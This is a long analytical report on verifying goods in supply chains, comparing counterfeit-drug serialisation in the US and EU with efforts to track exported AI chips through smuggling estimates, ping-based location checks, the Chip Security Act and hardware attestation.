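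In October 2025 a Florida jury convicted Safe Chain's owners, the brothers Charles and Patrick Boyd, of offences including conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. According to trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, the brothers bought more than 28,000 bottles for over $92.8 million between April 2020 and September 2021. They had at least five black-market suppliers. One, Peter Khaim, testified that he bought drugs from patients on the street, removed the labels and shipped the bottles in cardboard boxes, some of which he had found in the rubbish.

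Other defendants pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Lazaro Hernandez* describes a man who, according to the indictment, set up licensed wholesale companies in four states to sell illegally acquired drugs with false papers. The department's *Man Sentenced for Illegally Distributing Over $16M of Adulterated HIV Medication* covers Armando Herrera, who worked in a similar way. An overview by the campaign group Partnership for Safe Medicines, *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies*, links these prosecutions to Gilead's lawsuit and adds two more cases.

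| Defendant | Outcome | Scale of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Charles and Patrick Boyd, Safe Chain | Jury conviction; 20 and 18 years | Over 28,000 bottles, bought for $92.8 million |
| Adam Brosius, Safe Chain | Guilty plea; 97 months | Same scheme |
| Lazaro Hernandez | Guilty plea; 15 years | Over $230 million, according to the indictment |
| Armando Herrera | Guilty plea; 4 years 3 months | At least $16.7 million |
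| Boris Aminov and others | 39 years in total by December 2025 | At least $20 million in fraud on insurers, according to the charges |
| Steven Diamantstein, Scripts | Indicted in 2023; case pending | No verdict |

These amounts can't be added together because the cases overlap. Gentek, which Hernandez part-owned, sold the Boyds more than $42 million of the drugs in their case. The convictions also don't confirm Gilead's total of 85,247, which remains the company's own figure because it settled with hundreds of defendants.

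### Genuine bottles, invented histories

A serial number identifies a package, and only the seal connects it to the pills inside. The Miami Herald quotes texts from August 2020 in which Charles Boyd told his brother that a patient had opened a sealed bottle from Gentek and found a different medicine. One patient testified that he swallowed Seroquel, an antipsychotic, from a bottle labelled as his HIV drug and was unconscious for 24 hours. Pharmacies reported the wrong drug in bottles from Safe Chain at least a dozen times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*.

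Checking a genuine number on a refilled bottle would not have revealed any of this. The EU's anti-tampering device is meant to help, but the Commission admits that it can be less effective because there are no precise requirements for its design and checking. Sometimes only the patient notices. In a lawsuit filed in March 2025, Gilead alleges that a pharmacy in Queens sold counterfeit Biktarvy. The case began when a patient reported that a sealed bottle was eight tablets short. Gilead's investigators then found an old lot number, a false expiry date and the word "Manfacturaded" on the label.

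The pedigrees were easier to fake than the bottles. A pedigree is a list of sales, and in this trade the sellers wrote it themselves. Extra entries add no independent evidence, even if they make the list look more reassuring, because a crook who can invent one sale can invent four. The authorised distributors named in the pedigrees could have exposed a false sale by checking their own records, but a pharmacy had to ask them first. Most pharmacies had little reason to ask, since the supplier was a licensed company with its paperwork in order.

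The state of the bottles did arouse suspicion. Many were dirty or unsealed, and one pharmacy returned a batch with a photograph and a warning that it didn't meet safety standards. Safe Chain's director of compliance testified that she repeatedly raised concerns and that the Boyds ignored her. The Boyds also failed to report numerous incidents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Some people checked well, but their warnings went to the company selling the drugs.

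The US requirement to exchange records for individual packages took effect only in November 2023, two years after the Boyds' scheme ended, so the case doesn't test the finished American system. That system would make such a fraud harder, because a pedigree would have to name a specific package, and the maker and the real distributor would have their own records of it. But a maker that checks only whether it issued the number would approve a bought-back bottle, since the number is real. Someone would still have to become suspicious and trace the package to expose the fraud.

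When a pack's number is retired as it is dispensed, pharmacists can catch a reused number without suspecting anything. A bought-back bottle fails the scan at the next pharmacy, as does a fake with a number copied from a dispensed pack. The seller's paperwork makes no difference, because the maker supplies the numbers and an ordinary wholesaler can't add its own. But if a genuine pack and a copy are both unsold, the system accepts whichever is scanned first and raises the alarm at the second, so the fake may already have reached a patient.

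Checking serial numbers also requires a point at which the marked item is used up. A pharmacy dispenses each pack once, but a computer chip runs for years and its owner may lawfully resell it. Since nothing in a chip's life corresponds to dispensing, a registry would have to track each chip throughout its life.

### The falsified Ozempic pens

In October 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) warned that wholesalers in the EU and the UK had found fake pens of Ozempic, a diabetes drug in short supply. The pens had German labels and came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. Their batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers were copied from genuine packs, but when operators scanned the packs, the system showed the serial numbers as inactive. *L’EMA alerte sur la circulation de stylos Ozempic falsifiés* (2023), a notice from the French regulator ANSM, also describes the codes as already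 inactive or decommissioned.

EMA knew of no falsified pen that a legal pharmacy had dispensed. A laboratory that tested suspect pens found insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin, instead of Ozempic's active ingredient, semaglutide, according to EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*. Insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who doesn't need it.

The serial number was not the only sign that the pens were fake. The Austrian regulator considered them easy to tell from real ones, partly because their blue was darker, according to BASG's *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023). Scanning the number works even for a wholesaler who has never looked closely at a real pen, but only if the wholesaler does it. The German and Austrian authorities found that the wholesalers concerned had not followed required procedures, including security measures. The Austrian warning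 was also addressed to patients who had got pens directly from doctors without in-house pharmacies, where probably nobody retired the serial numbers.

It is harder to say how many fakes the European system has kept out overall. EMA recorded 30 potential falsification cases between 2011 and 2016 and 11 confirmed ones from 2019 to the Commission's report in 2024, but the two counts aren't comparable. All the national authorities that answered the Commission's survey thought their legal supply chain was already safe before the rules. Investigators find most fakes outside that chain, often on unauthorised websites, where no pharmacist scans the packs. The Commission believes the rules help keep illegal products out of the legal chain, which protects only people who use legal pharmacies.

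### Millions of false alarms

The European system's alarms are mostly false. The organisation that runs the hub reported an alert rate of 0.08% in December 2025, less than half the rate in January 2023 (Queirós, *EMVO and EMVS Update*). With about 14 billion transactions a year, that is roughly 11 million alerts a year. The Commission gives no exact share of false alarms, but with only 11 confirmed cases in five years, most alerts were almost certainly false, even if each case involved many packs. The main causes it lists are makers uploading wrong data, scanners misreading codes, and pharmacies retiring the same pack twice by mistake.

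If a pharmacist accidentally scans a pack twice, the system gives the same alert as it does for a second pack with a reused serial number, so staff can't tell from the screen whether they made a mistake or have a fake.

Mjaanes (2025), in *European Medicines Verification Organisation*, puts the number of packs at about 10 billion a year. If one in a million were fake and every fake set off one alert, 10,000 of the 11 million alerts a year would be real, or about one in 1,100. A pharmacist who assumed that each alert was an error would almost always be right. Finland has done much better, with an alert rate that fell to about 0.01% in 2025, according to Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish system. That is some 45 alerts on a typical weekday for the whole country. If all of Europe matched that rate, about one alert in 140 would be real under the same assumptions.

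False alarms weaken the system. Some pharmacists told the Commission's researchers that they don't retire a pack's serial number when they dispense it, because alerts cause delays and annoy patients. In September 2023 pharmacies and other dispensers failed to retire 26% of packs. By December 2025 the share had fallen to 10%, which is still about a billion packs a year whose numbers would pass a check if they turned up again after the patient had taken the pack home.

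Governments also let pharmacists dispense packs that had raised an alert, after examining them carefully, so that technical faults would not deprive patients of medicine. The organisers extended this "stabilisation period" several times, and six member states still allowed the practice in March 2024. In those countries, a fake with a reused number could raise an alert and still reach the patient if its packaging looked right.

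### The same four questions, two answers

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the signal? | The maker issues the number; each seller writes its own sales records | The maker issues and uploads the number; the pharmacy retires it |
| What does a dishonest holder gain? | The resale price of drugs it bought cheaply | The same, but only if the number is still valid or nobody acts on the alert |
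| What follows if it is missing? | A package without a number breaks the law; a missing electronic record may be lawful | The pharmacy can't retire the pack, and should not dispense it |
| Who checks, and against what? | Mainly a buyer with suspicions, against the maker's and sellers' records | The pharmacy, for every pack, against the registry |

Serial numbers on medicines, like security marks on banknotes, only protect people if someone checks them. Pharmacists have less to lose than shopkeepers by not checking, because a pharmacist who dispenses a fake has usually been paid for it, and the patient suffers the harm. The law can require pharmacists to scan medicines but can't give them a shopkeeper's incentive to check, so it is very important that scanning is quick and seldom raises a false alarm.

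### When a missing record is legal

American sellers were supposed to start exchanging package-level records in November 2023, but the FDA postponed full compliance group by group. FDA's *Waivers and exemptions beyond stabilization period* gave manufacturers and repackagers until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582* (2024) exempted small pharmacies until November 2026. In August 2026 the agency extended that exemption to 27 November 2027.

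A pharmacy counts as small if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. Many such pharmacies lack the money and systems to exchange data on every package, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026). The law requires the FDA to study whether they can afford the technology, and the extension gives the agency time to finish. The FDA must consider the results when it offers alternative ways to comply, including adjusted timelines, so the 2027 deadline may not be final.

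A missing package-level record is weak evidence of fraud when many honest sales are exempt from record-keeping. Suppose that 5 sales in 10,000 are fraudulent and have no record. If every honest sale requires a record and only 10 lack one, a third of the missing records belong to fraudulent sales. If a fifth of honest sales are exempt, about 2,000 of them also have no record, and the proportion falls to about one in 400.

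Investigators also can't easily set the exempt sales aside. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* confirms that small pharmacies, and the trading partners that use the exemption with them, don't have to notify the agency, so it has no list of who is relying on the exemption. To find out whether a gap is lawful, an investigator has to establish how many pharmacists and technicians the owner employed on a particular day. A register of exempt pharmacies would be a small burden by comparison, and would let the agency treat every other gap as suspect.

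Even with the exemption, pharmacies of every size must still buy only from authorised trading partners, and their packages must have a product identifier. On 1 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which counted as a dispenser under the law. According to *A Refill on Relief*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the FDA cited the company because it could not show that it had dealt only with authorised partners, and because it had handled products with no identifier. No exemption covered either failure, so the FDA could treat both as violations without first showing that the products were fake.

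## Can anyone tell where an exported AI chip is?

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has no routine way of learning where a chip goes after the first sale. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) writes, "We have no idea where they go". Each chip has a serial number, as a medicine pack does, but nobody scans the chip at its final destination and retires the number.

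Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and visits to foreign sites, and that these methods have exposed smuggling schemes. He says the aim is to break up the large rings, since no agency could stop every illegal sale. But the day-to-day evidence comes mostly from the companies that buy, resell and run the chips.

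### What buyers, resellers and inspectors report

Before a sale, an exporter asks who will use the chips and where. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged several people tied to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of the scale of smuggling, prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion of servers to a company that could not store or use so many, and that brokers then took most of them to China. The only firm figure prosecutors give for servers that reached China is $510 million, for April and May 2025.

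An exporter who checked only that the buyer was a company placing orders would have found nothing wrong. The alleged lie was about the use, which someone could have tested by comparing the orders with the buyer's floor space and electricity supply. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company long before the indictment became public. But if the charges are true, some of the seller's own employees took part in the scheme, so the seller's checks on its buyer were worth very little. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes a second, unrelated case from the same month, and finds shell companies, fake compliance audits and Southeast Asian intermediaries across the two cases. US officials have also reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026).

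Resellers' records have the same weakness as the pedigrees of the HIV drugs, because each seller writes its own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, proposed that BIS require a notification for every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. That would give BIS a registry covering a chip's whole life, although a smuggler could still fail to report a sale.

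Inspectors can count servers in person, but smugglers who know about an inspection in advance can deceive them. In written testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers warned of an inspection had misled inspectors about which servers they still had. A visit also doesn't always stop a deal. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, and Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged smuggling cases.

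Inspections are more useful when the inspector can compare his count with somebody else's figure. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports. Those chips could be in storage, in transit or somewhere that nobody counted, so the difference doesn't prove smuggling. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

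Inventory software is the newest source of evidence. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers about 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Such software can report only on machines that run it, so a customer with something to hide has a reason not to run it.

Some evidence comes from outside the supply chain. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to map how restricted chips reach Chinese users, including universities. US authorities have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*).

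### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, without naming its source. The best match is Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a closer figure of 452,000, but he counts "H100-equivalents" rather than chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. In that unit, Epoch AI's total is about 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

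Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways.

On the supply side, it added up the public allegations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up nine-tenths of that. It then reduced the figure, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived (for Megaspeed its model allows for no diversion at all), and scaled the result up for cases that nobody has found:

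smuggled = alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects.

Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and journalists detect 10% of smuggling, the total smuggled is 1.5 million. If they detect 25%, it is 600,000, and if they detect 80%, it is about 190,000. Epoch AI treats any detection rate from 10% to 80% as plausible. Its middle value of 25% rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chips.

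On the demand side, Epoch AI followed a CNAS method and multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. The middle of Epoch AI's assumed ranges for 2024 is about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI thinks 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which raises the estimate to about 146,000. The full model gives a higher figure because of a few very large dealers. This estimate also relies on the word of interested parties, since a dealer who wants customers may exaggerate his stock.

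The supply side gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the demand side about 700,000, which is reasonable agreement given how wide both ranges are. The published estimates, in numbers of chips with 90% intervals, are:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
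| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

An error in the CNAS work would carry through to the other two estimates, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. Juniewicz found more independent evidence, a $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade figures over the same two years. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro case, that would be around 100,000 chips through one country. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI chips, but it makes a total in the low thousands hard to believe.

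Epoch AI also reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who pays 100 for a server gains 50 to 100, before expenses. If the only penalty were losing the server, deterring the smuggler would require a detection rate of 33% to 50%, by the formula in the first section. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the actual rate is 25%. If the smuggler values the whole penalty, including the threat of prison, at 300, the required rate falls to between 14% and 25%. But investigators often learn of a shipment long afterwards, when they catch the smuggler over a later one, and by then the chips are in use.

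### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks could tell BIS sooner. GPS looks like the obvious tool, but it is a poor one here. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, an attacker can fake GPS signals, and real ones often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Most proposals instead use ping-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works like this:

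1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip has answered.
4. The server works out the greatest distance that a signal could have covered in that time.

Modern AI chips can already prove their identity in this way, and researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

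Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second. The signal has to go there and back, so

greatest distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km of fibre there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km of cable away. The straight-line distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and the chip needs some time to sign. A cautious verifier might allow for links faster than fibre, such as radio, which travels through air at nearly 300,000 km a second. That raises the limit to about 1,500 km.

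| Fastest reply | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by any link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km | 48 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a landmark in Singapore times replies from the Malaysian reseller's 600 servers. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply by fibre, and at least 13 by any link. If a chip answers in 10 milliseconds, it is not in mainland China.

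A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. A congested network or a roundabout route can add delay, whether or not the holder intends it. But the holder can't make a reply arrive sooner than the distance allows, because the signal's speed is limited and the chip can't sign the random number before receiving it. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be 4,000 km away, or it may be in the next building on a bad connection. The test can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far away.

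Because extra delay can only make a chip look more distant, the verifier can send many pings and keep the fastest reply. If five replies take 14, 11, 19, 12 and 30 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,100 km of the landmark, and the four slower replies don't weaken that conclusion. Using several landmarks narrows the location further, since the chip must lie inside the circle around each one.

To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would need the chip's signing key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. The smuggler could more easily let the chip stop answering pings, so a ping system's value depends on what the verifier does about chips that don't answer.

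Chips that are where they should be will sometimes fail the check as well. Suppose a data centre in Hanoi has a landmark in the same city. The Chinese border is roughly 140 km away, so only a reply within 1.4 milliseconds proves that the chip is on the Vietnamese side, and an ordinary detour through another city could use up that margin. Some secure data centres have no outside connection and can't answer any ping. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), accepts this loss of precision because timing is harder to fake than GPS.

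The method needs no new hardware. Nvidia would only have to update the chips' built-in software, according to AI Frontiers. But the update would work only on chips whose owners install it, so the chips already in China would stay out of the system.

### What CSET found when it compared the methods

The most thorough public comparison is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), which Feldgoise published with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in September. They compared five categories of method:

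- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips;
- mail-in inspections, in which the holder sends hardware in for checking;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification.

They judged each method against four criteria. Roughly, the verifier must be able to confirm the result (verifiable), the result must be close enough to the true location (accurate), the holder must not be able to manipulate it (secure), and the verifier must be able to repeat the check (repeatable). Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

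The emphasis on security makes sense because most of the rejected methods let the chip's holder control something the verifier needs to trust. Avellar gives the example of an AI-generated video tour. The good verdict on physical inspections is justified only when they are unannounced, and those in Allen's testimony were announced in advance.

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Physical inspections never found more than ping-based verification. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular choice of numbers, although all the scenarios share the model's basic structure.

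Pinging can find more diverted chips than random inspection for the same money because it checks every chip. In a hypothetical example, an exporter has 10,000 chips abroad, 100 of which are in China. Inspecting 500 chips at random, at $100 each, costs $50,000 and on average finds 5 of the diverted chips missing, or $10,000 per diverted chip. Pinging all 10,000 chips at $5 each also costs $50,000, but all 100 diverted chips fail the test, so the cost is $500 per diverted chip.

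The ping system, however, has produced only a list of chips that failed. If 200 chips that were never diverted also failed, inspectors have 300 chips to visit. At $2,000 a visit (a trip to see one chip costs more per chip than a trip to see hundreds), the total rises to $650,000, or $6,500 per diverted chip. The ping system is still cheaper in this example, but by much less. As with Europe's medicine packs, its usefulness in practice depends on how many false alarms it produces.

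CSET expects location verification to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and to improve enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. The researchers also warn that the method's shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention. One shortcoming is precision. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a reply within about a third of a millisecond. That is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai but not to identify a building, so CSET recommends following up the leads with physical inspections.

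CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip should be and to report when it is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A chip may change hands several times, and if each owner is responsible for reporting on it, the duty can lapse when the chip is sold. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a company that sells the chips has a conflict of interest. It would let companies choose their own methods at first, and would have BIS decide after a trial period whether to prescribe one.

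### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, is among its backers in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version on 26 March 2026. (Kozlowskyj writes that Congress approved it, but only the committee did.) That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent abroad. Rehman counts about four kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits and ping-based verification, any one of which would meet the requirement. The department would decide which to use.

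This flexibility fits CSET's advice to experiment first and allows for data centres without an outside connection, but it also lets the department settle for scheduled audits. The bill requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives a reluctant administration room to demand little. Rehman points out that the 2025 text had shorter deadlines, and assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened them.

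Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds, saying it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, quotes this line and replies that the bill explicitly forbids such things. The clause it cites provides only that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch. The government therefore can't use this law to demand such a mechanism, but the clause doesn't forbid anyone to build one.

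The worry about later steps also has some basis. The IAPS paper suggests that regulators could in future lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, once chips have the necessary features. A ping itself only has the chip sign a number, so the verifier learns which chip answered and how quickly. The security objection is therefore much stronger against what location checks might lead to than against the checks themselves, though any new software on a chip can have flaws and would need testing.

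The other main objection is feasibility. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque installations. Nvidia seems to have been less pessimistic in private. In November 2026 Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report that the company had told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation with a supporter of the bill, so it is not strong evidence. Nvidia's actions since then are better evidence.

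Voltgrid News reported on 30 November that Nvidia would require location verification from "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) also describes new restrictions on sales abroad. Nvidia can hardly claim that location checks are impossible when it requires them of its own customers. The requirement also makes a customer's failure to report a breach of the terms of sale.

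But Nvidia has given no start date for its scheme, under which it would check its own customers. Huang told the senators he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. Because that standard depends on what Nvidia believed, a seller could meet it more easily by looking less closely. The independent operator CSET proposes would remove this problem.

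The critics' stronger argument is that knowing a chip's location is of limited use. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would pass a ping test whether it served an American company's regional customers or belonged to a cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely from China together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Location checks would help only with the smuggled chips. CSIS also mentions an allegation that China's Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips directly from the manufacturer TSMC, which no check on Nvidia's exports would have revealed.

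The checks still have some use. If a chip must stay in Malaysia and answer pings, inspectors can visit it and question its operator. Supporters describe location verification as one layer of defence, and the evidence supports that modest claim.

### Where the bill stands

According to Grunewald, Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. In his written statement he presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling, but said that no company could stop it alone and promised to share information with the government.

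The Act had not become law by then. In mid-November Rehman described it as part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, with a final text due in December. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On the day of Huang's testimony, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China that members want in the package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

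If the Act passes in the committee's form, the duty to fit security mechanisms may not take effect until late 2027. Until then, location checks depend on the conditions in export licences and on what sellers choose to require.

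## Can a chip be trusted to report on itself?

Besides signing replies to pings, modern AI chips can use a secret key to sign an attestation, which is a statement of what hardware they are and what software they run. The chip makes the attestation inside the holder's building, so its value as evidence depends on whether the holder can get at the key.

### How a chip signs a statement

Attestation uses digital signatures, which need two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with everyone. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that message. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

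On Nvidia's AI chips the process is roughly as follows, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, and Nvidia's guide to its attestation services:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private key into the chip.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, which is its own signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
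3. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed. This is called secure boot. The chip also takes measurements, short numbers calculated from its firmware and settings, which come out differently if anyone has changed either.
4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, and the chip signs a statement containing that number and the measurements.
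5. The verifier checks the signature, asks Nvidia whether the certificate is still valid, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's list of correct values.

Suppose the Malaysian reseller has sold some of its 600 servers and replaced them with cheap machines carrying copied serial numbers. An inspector who only reads labels would miss the swap, but a request for an attestation would expose it, because the cheap machines don't have the original chips' keys. If the reseller edits a genuine chip's statement, the signature won't match, and if it resends last month's statement, the random number won't match the one in the new request. This is a much stronger check than the serial number on a medicine pack, which works for anyone who copies it until a pharmacist retires it.

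With a key installed at the factory, the maker also doesn't have to guard a chip all the way to the customer. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon says that tracking chips through secure rooms at a subcontractor would have turned a $2 chip into a $5 one. Infineon relies on a factory key instead, which lets the buyer confirm a chip's origin even without a paper trail.

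### What the signature leaves out

Attestation, like a ping test, does nothing about a server that never reports. The verifier needs the chip maker's registry to know that 600 reports are due. It also needs a rule for what happens when only 570 arrive. Nvidia's new reporting requirement for cloud companies outside the United States is one such rule.

Baker and colleagues describe a stricter mechanism, in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation that it is complying. The holder would no longer gain by keeping the chip silent, because a silent chip would lose most of its usefulness. But somebody else would have the power to throttle the chip, which is what Nvidia means by a kill switch. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the verifier see each confirmation without being able to withhold it.

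Most AI rules also concern more than an attestation covers. An attestation shows that a genuine chip is running genuine firmware in a certain configuration, and a chip training a forbidden model can produce the same valid attestation. Checking a training run would require the chip to sign a record of the code and data that produced the model. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that does a limited version of this. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a system for attesting the properties of large generative models, but it assumes the Nvidia chip's hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

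Another limitation is that Nvidia in effect verifies the credentials it issues to its own chips. When a customer asks Intel's attestation service about an Nvidia chip, Intel passes the evidence to Nvidia's service and copies the answer into its reply. This may be acceptable for enforcing an American export rule, but Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre would have to rely on an American company's answer.

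Honest owners sometimes fail the check too. Nvidia introduced a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some of its Hopper chips, so that customers don't have to return them. The repair changed the chips' measurements, and older drivers flagged the repaired chips as suspect. Nvidia explained in an advisory that such failures might come from the repair rather than a security breach. A newer driver fixed the problem, but a verifier who took every failure as proof of tampering would have wrongly accused owners of repaired chips.

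### A defence built for someone else

Nvidia built attestation to support confidential computing, which protects a customer's data on someone else's computer. A hospital that rents chips from a cloud company may not want the company's staff to read its patients' records. The chip and the main processor therefore keep the hospital's job in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt the data that passes between them. The hospital asks for an attestation before it sends any data. The cloud company wants this check to succeed because it is selling the service.

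In verification, the owner of the building is the suspect, which changes almost everything about the problem:

| | Customer renting a chip | Verifier checking the chip's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the suspect? | Other customers and the operator's software | The owner and its staff |
| How long does the suspect have the hardware? | Often only remotely or briefly | For years, with spare machines to practise on |
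| What if the machine goes silent? | The customer loses service | The owner may be hiding a violation |
| What if someone defeats one machine? | The customer's secrets may be gone | One chip among thousands escapes the check |

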